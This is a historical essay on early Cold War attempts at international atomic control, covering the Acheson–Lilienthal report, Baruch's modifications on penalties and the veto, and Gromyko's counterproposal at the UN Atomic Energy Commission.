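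The campaigners had a reasonable case for appealing to fear, because people rarely act on a danger they know about but do not feel, and most Americans in 1946 were in that position. The Catholic journal *Commonweal* thought fear might achieve what morality could not. If three-quarters of the public would not admit to being worried after a year of warnings, a calmer campaign might have had even less effect.

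The same evidence counts against Boyer's larger claim that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War were rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated, because too few people were terrified. Boyer himself names Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria as other reasons for the movement's decline, and either could explain the demand for more weapons without the scientists' influence.

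Eberhart describes how the campaign could have helped the case for arming without causing panic or hatred. Many people found the bomb's power reassuring because they thought no government would dare to start a war in which someone might use it. Vivid accounts of ruined cities could strengthen this belief in deterrence, and people who held it could conclude that the United States should keep its bombs.

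Opinion after the Soviet test also suggests that fear could increase support for both arms control and new weapons. According to Graham, support for negotiating and support for stopping bomb production as part of international control both rose above 60 percent in October 1949. Three months later the public backed the hydrogen bomb. Many Americans evidently wanted both an agreement and a larger arsenal in case there was none. This fits Boyer's more modest warning that campaigners who frighten people cannot control what they will then support.

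### Where opinion affected policy

Graham argues that public opinion helped force a reluctant Truman administration into negotiations. Bohr, Bush and Stimson had failed to get international control onto the president's agenda while the bomb was secret. After Hiroshima, Truman committed to talks even though most of his cabinet opposed Stimson's proposal. James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, also came to support negotiating. The State Department was paying for confidential polls, and Byrnes had one done within 24 hours.

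The general argument is plausible, but the polls are weak evidence for it. Truman announced his intention to negotiate on October 3, 1945. The surveys Graham cites as evidence of strong public support for negotiations date from December and the following March, and the overnight poll was also in December. These polls may have encouraged Byrnes to continue, but they came too late to explain the original decision. In his memoirs, Truman credits pressure from the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, who was under pressure from his own party and public.

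Public opinion more clearly limited what the government could offer. Cabinet members discussed a poll on sharing the secret when they first debated international control in September 1945. Opponents then leaked a story that Stimson's side wanted to give the bomb away. Truman denied it, and later wrote that handing over the bomb had never been up for discussion. Advocates of control had to begin by explaining that they were not proposing to give the bomb away. The public's enthusiasm for inspection also helped senators who insisted that safeguards come before any exchange of information.

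The public did not demand that the talks succeed. In polls in February 1946 and February 1947, more than 60 percent approved of the government's handling of atomic energy, even though the talks had failed by the second poll. An administration could therefore satisfy most voters by being seen to negotiate, without making further concessions.

Public opinion left some room for a bolder policy. In November 1946 slightly more people supported than opposed a one-year halt in making bombs to help the negotiations, though most rejected giving up the weapons unilaterally. Graham thinks the advocates of control missed such openings because they paid little attention to polls. Bernard Baruch followed the polls and the press closely. When a colleague on the American delegation suggested ending the talks early, he refused, saying they must go on "until the people generally come to the opinion we have".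 That autumn, as support for building bombs grew and trust in the Soviet Union fell, he asked permission to bring the talks to a vote.

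## What did the Acheson–Lilienthal plan propose, and how much of it came from scientists?

The plan that Baruch was defending that autumn began as a report that five consultants wrote for the State Department in less than eight weeks at the start of 1946. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them. They took their account of the danger largely from the atomic scientists, but most of their proposed solution was new.

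### From Stimson's memorandum to a UN commission

Ten days before he retired as Secretary of War, Stimson asked Truman to approach Moscow directly. At Potsdam he had wondered whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state. But in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that the Soviets would only resent a demand for internal reform, and that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make them work harder to build their own. He suggested that the United States offer to stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and to impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent. He cared less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. He admitted that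 he was gambling on their good faith and might help them get a bomb slightly sooner.

Stimson thought the offer had to come from the United States, with British backing. He expected the Soviets to ignore a proposal from a large conference of nations. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him, supported the idea in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but the cabinet was divided. The government instead talked first to Britain and Canada and then went to the United Nations, with little preparation. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes told his colleagues on October 23 that Truman had expressed no views on what to discuss with the British Prime Minister, who was due in less than three weeks.

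Vannevar Bush sent Byrnes a memorandum on November 5 that proposed proceeding by stages, so that the United States could test Soviet good faith before giving up anything important. Governments would first exchange basic science, then build up a system of inspection, and finally agree to keep fissile material for peaceful uses. In a supplement, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that in the meantime the United States could go on making the explosive material but store it as metal bars, and later invite international inspectors to confirm it was still in that form (*Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*). The country would give up only the time it would need to turn the bars into bombs. Even Groves was therefore willing to accept a delay to reassure other governments, and Lilienthal's board would also rely on delay, on a much larger scale.

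The American, British and Canadian leaders adopted the stages but not the prohibitions. They called for work "by separate stages", starting with exchanges of scientists and information, followed by a survey of raw materials, according to the text in *Addison to Chifley*, a British cable to the Australian government. The Department of Energy recounts that in Moscow that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda and surprised Byrnes by agreeing so readily to a UN commission.

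The General Assembly adopted the Moscow text unchanged, without a dissenting vote, on January 24, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) lists four subjects on which the new UNAEC was to make proposals: exchanging basic scientific information, ensuring that nations used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments, and protecting states that complied from those that cheated. The United States had helped create the commission but did not yet have a proposal to make to it.

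### Two committees and one physicist

On January 7, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes asked them only to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". At their first meeting, they decided they could not design safeguards without a plan for international control, and that other countries would expect the American delegate to bring one. On January 23 they gave the job to a board of consultants who could work on it nearly full-time.

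Lilienthal, the board's chairman, ran a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Three of the others were also managers. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. Thomas and Winne had both worked on the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer was the fifth member.

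Oppenheimer's October meeting with Truman, at which he spoke of having blood on his hands, had gone badly. Truman was still annoyed the following May, when he wrote to Acheson that Oppenheimer was a "cry-baby scientist" who had spent most of the visit wringing his hands. But Oppenheimer's influence on the plan depended on the good opinion of Acheson, Bush and Conant, which he had, rather than on Truman's.

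Oppenheimer's first task was to teach, because the board decided that it had to understand the physics before it could judge any scheme of control. He and the other technically qualified members explained it to the rest. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the formal title of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) described how much this changed their minds. At first they expected only to list some alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month of study and visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, the five members, who had started far apart, agreed on a single plan. They thought that other people who studied the same facts might agree too. This was optimistic, since the diplomats in New York would have to answer to their governments and would not have Oppenheimer to guide them.

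Historians generally treat the plan as mostly Oppenheimer's. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls him its primary author, and the Department of Energy says that the board followed his lead in proposing an international authority. Franck's committee had proposed rationing uranium ore in June 1945, and Groves was already buying up as much of the world's supply as he could, so a history from Y-12, the Oak Ridge weapons plant, is too generous in also crediting Oppenheimer with the idea of controlling uranium mining. His contribution was to combine control of the ore with international ownership of everything that led from it to a bomb.

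### Why the board gave up on policing national plants

The consultants began, as most people did, by trying to make inspection work. The War Department committee that had taken over the movement's inspection studies that winter helped them. They learned from its work that inspectors would have to know as much as the people running the plants and watch every stage from mine to weapon, because checks at any one point could fail.

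The board therefore expected a pure police force to fall behind. Operators who made a discovery would have good reason to hide it, and inspectors who did no research would be looking for outdated methods. Foreigners asking questions in factories and tracking where scientists worked would also cause resentment, in the United States as much as anywhere, and every search would amount to a public accusation of bad faith.

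Even countries that signed honestly might start to cheat, because a government that suspected its neighbor of diverting plutonium would have a strong reason to begin its own secret program, and its neighbor could reason the same way. The board thought no police force could settle this rivalry.

Under international ownership, a national reactor would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out where its plutonium was going or what the government meant to do with it. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". Other governments could react to the opening of an unauthorized mine without waiting to learn what the ore was for.

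This is the board's best argument, but it applies better to open activity than to hidden activity. With the authority owning the plants, governments would have no legal national plants from which to divert material, but ownership would not reveal a secret plant in a closed country. The board's confidence on this point varied. In one chapter it wrote that it was not claiming a vast bomb program would be impossible to conceal, and in another that a program large enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide". The second claim rested on the number of difficult steps involved and on the authority's control of uranium ore, without which a hidden reactor would be useless.

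The board still wanted some inspection. Surveyors could enter any region to look for ore, and the authority's engineers would visit the plants it licensed, preferably while giving useful technical advice. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in. The country could presumably refuse, but a refusal would be a warning sign.

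### Dangerous and safe activities

To keep the authority from taking over all of nuclear science, the consultants had to separate dangerous activities from safe ones. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough fissile material of suitable quality, or turning that material into a weapon. An activity could be dangerous even if it was far from enough on its own to make a bomb. A plant also counted as dangerous if its operators could convert it to bomb production with minor changes.

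| Activity | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Dangerous | Produces plutonium, along with heat for power |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads to weapons |
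| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Provides no bomb material |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe under license | Uses and makes too little material |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Diversion would be slow and conspicuous |

The board admitted that large power reactors, with capacities of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, were a borderline case. Governments or companies could run them on fuel leased from the international authority. But the authority, which would have a monopoly on dangerous reactors, would first have to make the fuel in them. Those reactors would produce about as much power as the safe ones, so the authority would generate about half of the world's atomic electricity. This was much less intrusive than owning the whole industry, but a country that came to rely on atomic power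 would depend on a foreign body for about half of that power and for the fuel to produce the rest.

The consultants knew that new discoveries would move the line between safe and dangerous work. They wanted the international authority to keep reviewing that line, but did not settle who would decide disputed cases. If engineers found that a licensed kind of reactor could be used for weapons, a government might have to hand over power stations it had already built. The consultants listed this among the difficult questions negotiators would have to answer when they wrote a charter.

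### What the Atomic Development Authority would do

The board proposed giving the dangerous activities to an Atomic Development Authority (ADA), a new agency under the United Nations with its own charter. The ADA would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also build and operate the plants that made fissile material, and would still own that material when it leased some to others. Its only large inspection program would cover raw materials.

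The ADA would also do research, including on bombs. The board argued that guards who did not understand atomic explosives would not recognize a new way of making them. Banning the research would be hard to enforce and would leave everybody ignorant of how much worse the weapons could get. But this meant that only the ADA's staff would have a legal right to study atomic weapons anywhere in the world. The board suggested that a UN body oversee the ADA, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, but did not discuss what might happen if the ADA's scientists took their knowledge home.

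The word "Development" in the ADA's name was important to the board's case. Its members compared a force whose only job was to catch others to the agents who had enforced Prohibition. They hoped the ADA could attract talent as the airlines did, by offering people a part in a growing industry. Inspectors who had designed reactors would also be harder to fool. The reasoning is sensible, but it depended on atomic power growing quickly. The board expected working demonstration plants within a few years, but a longer wait before power reactors became common.

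The plan depended even more on rich uranium ore staying scarce. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, prospectors had found so much uranium that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The board had asked only that its assumptions hold for a decade or two, so its error was smaller than it might seem. An ADA already surveying the world in 1947 would have known about the new deposits early, but it would have had to buy or lease far more of them, in far more countries, than the board expected.

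### Why the board wanted to spread the plants around

In 1946 every large plant for making fissile material was in the United States. The board of consultants pointed out that other countries therefore had to rely on American good intentions for their security against atomic attack, unless they built plants of their own. Transferring Hanford and Oak Ridge to the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would not by itself reduce the danger to other countries, because the American army could quickly take the plants back. The board did not think any UN guard could stop a great power from seizing plants on its own soil.

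The Acheson–Lilienthal plan proposed to put comparable plants and stockpiles in several countries, with their distribution written into the charter of the Atomic Development Authority (ADA). A country that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could do the same. Security would determine which countries got the plants. Each host could choose a site that suited its economy, and the ADA would sell it the power.

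Someone would therefore have to build the equivalent of Hanford in the Soviet Union, with American knowledge, and train people to run it. The United States would give up its lead and bring its main rival closer to a bomb. The board answered that the lead would disappear anyway, and that it was better for rivals to be equally far from a bomb, with plants that everyone could see, than to race in secret.

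### A seizure, step by step

Suppose that, after the plan has been running for several years, a large country's army seizes the ADA reactor, enrichment plant and stock of denatured fissile material on its territory.

If a government seized the plants run by the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), other governments would know almost at once. The ADA would recruit its staff from many countries, so the army seizing the plants would have to expel or detain foreigners. The seizure would break the charter whatever its purpose, so nobody would need to prove what the government meant to do with the plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described such a seizure as an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal".

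A country that seized Atomic Development Authority (ADA) plants would not yet have an atomic bomb. The ADA would have kept its stockpiles small and, where it could, stored them in a form unsuitable for weapons. The board estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to significantly affect a war. During that year, other states with ADA plants could take them over and start making bombs too, or act together against the first country while it still had only conventional weapons. The board hoped no government would ever attempt a seizure, because one that expected this response would see little to gain.

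The argument is stronger than most of the earlier proposals because it gives governments a reason not to cheat, rather than requiring them to trust one another's promises. It would still give some protection if the ADA or the United Nations collapsed. But the board did not explain how it arrived at a year, and several things could shorten the wait or weaken the response.

One problem is that a government planning a seizure could design its bomb in advance and practice with the explosives. This work would be illegal, but it would need only a small laboratory and no uranium. Its rivals would start behind because they would begin their own programs on the day of the seizure. The board's estimate was also of the time needed to make enough bombs to affect a war. A country might have one or two much sooner, and by the movement's own reasoning a single plane with one bomb could destroy a city.

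Countries without plants would have to rely on those that had them. The year of warning would help only if governments acted on it, and the board did not say who would decide on a response or what it should be. A clear warning did not guarantee action, since European governments had seen Germany rearm in the 1930s and had not stopped it.

### Denaturing and the warning time

Much of the delay was supposed to come from denaturing, which meant adding an isotope that ordinary chemistry could not remove. To remove it, a country would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Barnard and colleagues wrote that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium would work in reactors with no essential loss, but that no known method could make an effective bomb from them without first removing the denaturant. They conceded that more ingenious weapon designs might change this, but only after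 a major scientific effort.

The board could not publish the technical details, and some newspaper readers concluded that scientists had found a way to make atomic energy harmless. To correct this misunderstanding, Groves called together twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board. The State Department released their statement on April 9, twelve days after publishing the report. The Atomic Archive reproduces the statement with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The scientists wrote that denaturing was helpful but could not provide adequate safety alone. They also disclosed that some denatured material could still be used to make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

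Their estimates show how much the warning time depended on what else a country had.

| Starting point | Estimated time | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized ADA plants and stocks | A year or more | Enough bombs to influence a war | Board |
| Fuel from one licensed power reactor | Two or three years | A small number of bombs | Board |
| Denatured material and no separation plant | One to three years | A significant number of bombs | April statement |
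| Denatured material and a working separation plant | Some months | Significant bomb production | April statement |

The last row weakens the seizure example. The scientists warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay unless governments could be reasonably sure that no separation plants existed. They were presumably thinking of secret plants, but under the board's plan the ADA would build separation plants and spread them among the great powers. A country that seized one along with a stock of denatured uranium would have both the material and the means to purify it. It might have to adapt the plant first, but the delay could still be months rather than a year.

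Denaturing turned out not to work for plutonium. The isotope that would be added is plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons on its own. These can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished squeezing the metal, so the bomb blows apart early. But plutonium-240 can also fission in a bomb, and even a simple design that went off early could release energy equal to about a thousand tons of TNT. Better designs can avoid much of the problem. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of plutonium-240. International inspectors now treat almost all plutonium as material that a country could use directly in a weapon.

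The idea worked better for uranium. Mixing uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 makes a bomb impractically large, and governments still distinguish uranium with more than 20 percent uranium-235 from uranium with less. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. But a country that starts with this fuel has already done most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, and modern centrifuges can do the rest in plants much smaller and easier to hide than Oak Ridge.

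Uranium-238 causes another difficulty, because it turns into plutonium inside a reactor. The board had written that its safe power reactors would produce no new fissile material as long as nobody added uranium or thorium. This could not have been true of reactors running on denatured uranium, because the denaturant was uranium-238. They would have produced some plutonium, and denaturing could not make that plutonium safe.

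### What the board left open

The consultants called their work "a place to begin", and the State Department published it on March 28 as a basis for discussion, not as American policy. They proposed no punishment for a country that broke the rules. According to the Department of Energy, they deliberately left this out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. The omission also fit their reasoning, since if a great power seized the plants, the other powers would have to decide whether to fight it, even if the plan had listed penalties.

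They did not mention the veto either, though their suggestion that the Security Council might supervise the ADA would have raised the issue immediately. Baruch later centered his changes on sanctions and the veto.

The plan was clearer about the order of the early steps than about their dates. The ADA had to begin with raw materials, because nothing else would be secure until it controlled them. It would later take over the production plants, and finally the work on explosives. The United States would release its information in the same order. Delegates at the United Nations would need enough theory to judge the plan, the ADA would need most of the remaining science when it opened, and the design of the bomb could wait until the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by up to a year, though it doubted that any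 country could build a bomb in five years.

The board left the rest of the timetable to negotiation, arguing that the dates would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it would work. This left the hardest part of the problem out of the report. Until the final stages, the United States would have bombs and other countries would have only its promise to give them up. The board reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway through, their country would still be "in a favorable position", which a Soviet reader could see as a description of the risk to the Soviet Union.

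Wu attributes the plan's step-by-step approach to the insistence of Acheson's committee, whose members emphasized it in the letter they sent to Byrnes with the report. They wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the ADA began work. The United States would have to stop at some point, but its government would decide when later. The plan was equally vague about what would happen to the country's existing bombs.

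These gaps helped the committee agree. Groves signed the committee's letter, which praised the report as the most constructive analysis its members had seen. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that people join coalitions for international control for different reasons. Someone who wanted to keep the monopoly as long as possible could support a plan that started with a worldwide uranium survey and dealt with the American bombs later.

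### Which ideas came from the movement?

The board started from the movement's first two points, which were already official policy when it met. The American, British and Canadian leaders had stated in their declaration of November 15, 1945, that there could be no adequate defense against atomic weapons and that no country could have a monopoly of them. The board also rejected the belief that the bomb depended on "a few simple, static secrets", much as the Chicago association had done in a statement quoted in Time's *international heads up*.

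Scientists had also proposed several of the plan's tools earlier. Franck's committee had suggested accounting for every pound of uranium and denaturing fissile material. The Jeffries Report had called for an international administration with police powers. Bush and Conant had proposed inspectors who could go anywhere. Bohr had supplied the hope that governments would learn to trust each other by working together, a view Oppenheimer held strongly. In a 1948 essay that Wu quotes, Oppenheimer recalled that control had always seemed possible only through close collaboration between people of many nationalities. He had wanted to see whether atomic energy could be used to break down barriers between nations.

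The board's main departure from earlier proposals was to stop relying on inspection. Those proposals had mostly left the plants with national governments and differed on how to monitor them. The board instead proposed an international monopoly, a division between dangerous and safe activities, and a balance of plants among rival powers.

Some of this probably came from the managers. Lilienthal had spent years running a public corporation that owned large plants and sold power to local distributors, and the ADA would have done something similar for the world. The report is full of a manager's concerns, such as recruitment, audits, leases and who pays for transmission lines. But the credit cannot be divided neatly, because the consultants worked together almost every day and signed the result unanimously. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Summerscales, traces the report's philosophy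 to Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on "something other than secrecy". Nobody could build a bomb without uranium, so the ADA could let knowledge spread as long as it controlled the ore.

### How the Federation received the plan

The Federation endorsed the report, which gave the scientists a detailed proposal to support after months of campaigning for "world control" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. The plan also left most research open, which the Los Alamos association had promised was possible under international control. Even Teller, who had objected when that association presented world control as a technical conclusion, welcomed the report in an April 1946 *Bulletin* article titled "A Ray of Hope".

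Their support came with reservations. Farrington Daniels and Glenn Seaborg, both members of the Chicago association, were among the twelve scientists who signed the April statement on denaturing. They thought the plan was sound enough to defend, but did not want the public to believe that denaturing had made atomic energy safe.

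## What did Baruch change, and how did the talks at the United Nations end?

Truman nominated Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UNAEC on March 18, 1946, ten days before the State Department published the consultants' report. Baruch kept most of their plan, but he added penalties for violators, which no country could veto, let nations keep their uranium mines, and made the end of American bomb production depend on a working control system. Ten of the UNAEC's twelve members approved a report based on his plan that December, but the Soviet Union did not, and the talks deadlocked in 1948.

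### Why Truman chose Baruch

Baruch was a wealthy 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties but had no background in atomic energy. Wu concludes that the administration chose him mainly for his political standing, hoping he would give it more freedom to negotiate. The Senate would have to approve any treaty, and in March 1946 senators were preoccupied with spies and the atomic secret.

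The choice of Baruch reassured the Senate. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing, but only after Baruch assured the committee in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and sign nothing without the consent of Congress. Baruch was supposed to widen the government's options, but these assurances ruled some of them out from the start.

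Baruch also expected to make policy. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report because he thought it might reduce him to a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him they would consider his views. He and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power Baruch had received. His closest aides included John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, both bankers, and Fred Searls, a mining engineer.

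At first Baruch hoped to negotiate the abolition of all weapons. Byrnes told him this would be a serious mistake, and a member of McMahon's Senate committee advised him to stick to his assignment. Wu suggests that Baruch, confined to atomic energy, compensated by demanding the most secure atomic agreement he could imagine. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits his June speech, in which he said that a country would need a guarantee against germ weapons, gas and perhaps "war itself" before it gave up a winning weapon.

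### Why the scientists would not work for him

Baruch asked Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board to stay on and advise him. Both groups declined, partly because they wanted to be free to criticize him. Oppenheimer refused to become his scientific adviser, and Baruch gave the job to Richard Tolman, who had held the same position under Groves.

Oppenheimer explained the plan to Baruch's team at Baruch's home on April 5. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told them that the plan was entirely incompatible with the existing Soviet system. He thought the United States should make an honorable proposal anyway and find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. He also had great faith that the American people would act quickly if another country broke the agreement.

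Hancock did not share this faith. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming, but other countries had not prepared, and he doubted that the United States would have gone to war even with official proof. He called this "the crux of the issue". It was the weakest point of a plan that relied on warning, and Baruch responded by writing the punishment into the treaty.

The consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed this when the two sides met. They did not think penalties would work under existing political conditions. Lilienthal conceded that his plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch later also asked the military chiefs. Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces liked the idea. None of this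 changed Baruch's mind, and he persuaded Truman to approve both the penalties and the end of the veto over them.

The scientists kept their independence by refusing to join Baruch, but this left his delegation without anyone who had written the plan. Hancock was glad to be rid of them. He thought scientists were right not to compromise in science, but that the habit did harm when they carried it into politics. This was an odd complaint from Baruch's delegation, since Baruch himself refused to compromise on the veto.

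### The two plans compared

Baruch presented the American plan at the UNAEC's opening session on June 14. His delegation had kept it so secret that two days earlier H. V. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister who would chair the next meeting, was still waiting to learn how much of the Acheson–Lilienthal report the plan would keep (Evatt 1946, *Evatt to Chifley*).

| Point | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch's speech, June 1946 |
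|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None | The treaty fixes penalties for five kinds of violation |
| Veto | Not mentioned | No veto over punishing violators |
| Mines | ADA owns or leases the deposits and runs the mines | ADA has "dominion"; the form of control depends on the deposit |
| Survey of raw materials | ADA's first task | One of ADA's earliest tasks, and never-ending |
| Dangerous plants | ADA owns and runs them | ADA manages them and owns what they produce |
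| Stages | Negotiators settle most of the order and all the dates | The charter fixes the stages or a way of moving between them |
| American bombs | The US government decides later when to stop making them | Production stops once control works and punishments are in place |

The consultants had proposed most of the fourteen measures Baruch listed, including the ADA's monopoly on research into atomic explosives and the distribution of its plants around the world. Baruch improved on their report by saying openly that the public had overestimated denaturing.

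Historians disagree about whether Baruch made one major change or several. Wu describes enforcement as his major contribution, which is understandable because the provisions on penalties and the veto are the only parts of his speech with no counterpart in the consultants' report. Zaidi and Dafoe instead write of "important modifications", a view that depends on giving weight to changes that look like rewording, above all his treatment of the mines.

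Searls did not believe an international body could manage all the world's uranium. Mining executives came to Baruch with the same objection, and one warned that international managers would upset wages. Hancock added that uranium was sometimes a byproduct of mines that a country depended on for other metals, and that taking over such mines would violate the rights of private enterprise. He preferred more inspection. Acheson replied that the Soviets would never accept inspection as the main safeguard. They left the argument unsettled, and the word "dominion" could cover either solution. A later American memorandum explained that the ADA would own all the uranium and thorium that miners produced, while nations and companies could keep running the mines under its supervision.

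This change mattered because it would have made an unauthorized mine harder to spot. With lawful national mines all over the world, inspectors would again have had to watch private operators and check their accounts. Still, later uranium discoveries confirmed Searls's doubts.

The survey of raw materials changed much less. In both plans, the ADA would carry it out near the beginning, after governments had agreed on a charter. Baruch added that nobody could make fair plans for producing and distributing uranium until everyone knew where it was. Uranium deposits, which the Soviet Union treated as secret, would therefore be among the first things other countries had to reveal.

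Wu finds that Baruch did not develop the idea of stages beyond the Acheson–Lilienthal report. That is true of the timetable, which he also left unspecified. But Acheson's committee had deliberately avoided saying when the United States should stop making bombs, so a president could still have offered to stop early as a gesture. Baruch said that an adequate control system had to be in effective operation first, with punishments set up. He offered his proposals as a basis for discussion. Six days later, according to a transcript published by the Truman Library (1946), Truman told reporters that Baruch had stated United States policy at the president's direction, which left less room for discussion.

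The Federation continued to support the American proposal because Baruch had kept the idea its members valued most, an international body that would run the dangerous plants. Some thought he had made a mistake over the veto, but they had little reason to campaign against a plan that was still mostly the one they had endorsed in April. They were also still busy with the McMahon bill that June.

### Gromyko's counterproposal

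Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on June 19 without discussing Baruch's plan directly. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed a treaty whose signatories would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making or keeping them, and to destroy their existing stocks within three months. Each country would also pass laws to punish anyone who broke the agreement.

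Control would come afterwards. In a second paper, Gromyko proposed two committees to organize the UNAEC's work, and the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the details home that evening. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would look for ways to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy, and would consider policing, the organization of control and a system of sanctions. Gromyko also stressed unanimity among the great powers, which everyone understood to mean the veto.

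Wu quotes a historian of Soviet policy who thought these proposals "constituted no plan at all", because they amounted to a few principles and an agenda. That is a fair description of their provisions for enforcement. Gromyko did not say who would inspect what, and the treaty would have taken effect before any inspectors existed. In its first three months the United States would have destroyed its bombs, while every other country would have given up only the right to build them. Soviet officials acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control once the first was in force.

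Gromyko's proposal had two advantages over Baruch's. It named a date for getting rid of existing bombs, which Baruch's did not, and it applied the same rule to every country. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its arsenal for an unstated period while other countries opened their territory to surveyors. According to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, Gromyko asked that summer why any country should stockpile atomic weapons if all agreed that atomic energy should serve only peaceful purposes. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini that July.

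Gromyko explained his position further in closed committee meetings. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said on July 31 that it was wrong to think the Soviet Union wanted only national punishments. He said the Security Council could take international action and impose sanctions if necessary, though the Soviet Union would have had a veto over them. He thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. The Greymouth Evening Star reported his complaint that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or get no agreement. By then he had told the committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in separate parts.

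Each plan required the other side to take the first serious risk. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

### The argument over the veto

Baruch told the UNAEC that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system", and that pretending otherwise would be a deception. He wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto on this one subject.

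Baruch's main reason was that a debate in the Security Council could use up much of the time before a violator had a bomb. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. "To delay may be to die." He accepted the consultants' estimate that a country that seized an ADA plant could build a bomb in twelve months, but added that secret preparations might make that time much shorter. In private he put it at three months to a year. His argument reflected an expectation that the violator would be the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and the Soviet delegation had already used its veto frequently in the Council's first months.

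The columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, both thought the veto question was beside the point. If the Soviet Union seized the ADA plants on its territory and began making bombs, other governments would have to decide whether to go to war with a great power. Their decision would depend on whether they were willing to fight, with or without a Soviet veto. The treaty would already have broken down, and each government would be free to act as it thought best.

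Baruch's own delegation strengthened this argument in a July memorandum. The delegation pointed out that Article 51 of the Charter lets countries defend themselves, alone or together, against armed attack, and suggested that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. If the other powers had a legal right to respond to a seizure without asking the Security Council, they hardly needed to abolish the veto.

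Lippmann and Wallace were right about an open breach by a great power, but the veto could matter for other violations. A smaller country might run an unlicensed reactor under the protection of a permanent member. Other governments might want to respond with a trade embargo, which works badly unless most countries join. A Council decision would oblige them to join, but the permanent member could veto it. A promise of punishment made in advance might also deter a government that hoped its rivals would hesitate. Baruch's demand therefore had some value, though it had the least value against an open breach by a great power, the case that worried him most.

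Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishments also put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. The American government had itself wanted a veto in 1945, because it would not let other countries order its troops into action. Under Baruch's plan, seven of the Security Council's eleven members could in theory have voted to punish the United States, but most members were friendly to it, so Americans had little to fear. The Soviet Union had almost no friends on the Council. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official whom Wu quotes, thought that Soviet leaders would see the proposal as an attack on the whole postwar settlement, which rested on agreement among the great powers.

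At the meeting on June 19, Britain, China, Brazil, Mexico and Canada spoke in support of the American plan. The Canadian delegate also agreed with Baruch about the veto, but advised the UNAEC not to worry too much about procedure until it had settled what an authority would need in order to exist. This was good advice, but Baruch did not take it. Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch had given the Soviets a chance to reject the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the Charter in public and say less about inspectors and foreign managers, which they disliked at least as much. Dropping the demand about the veto would have exposed that disagreement sooner, but would not have removed it.

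### What the scientific committee found

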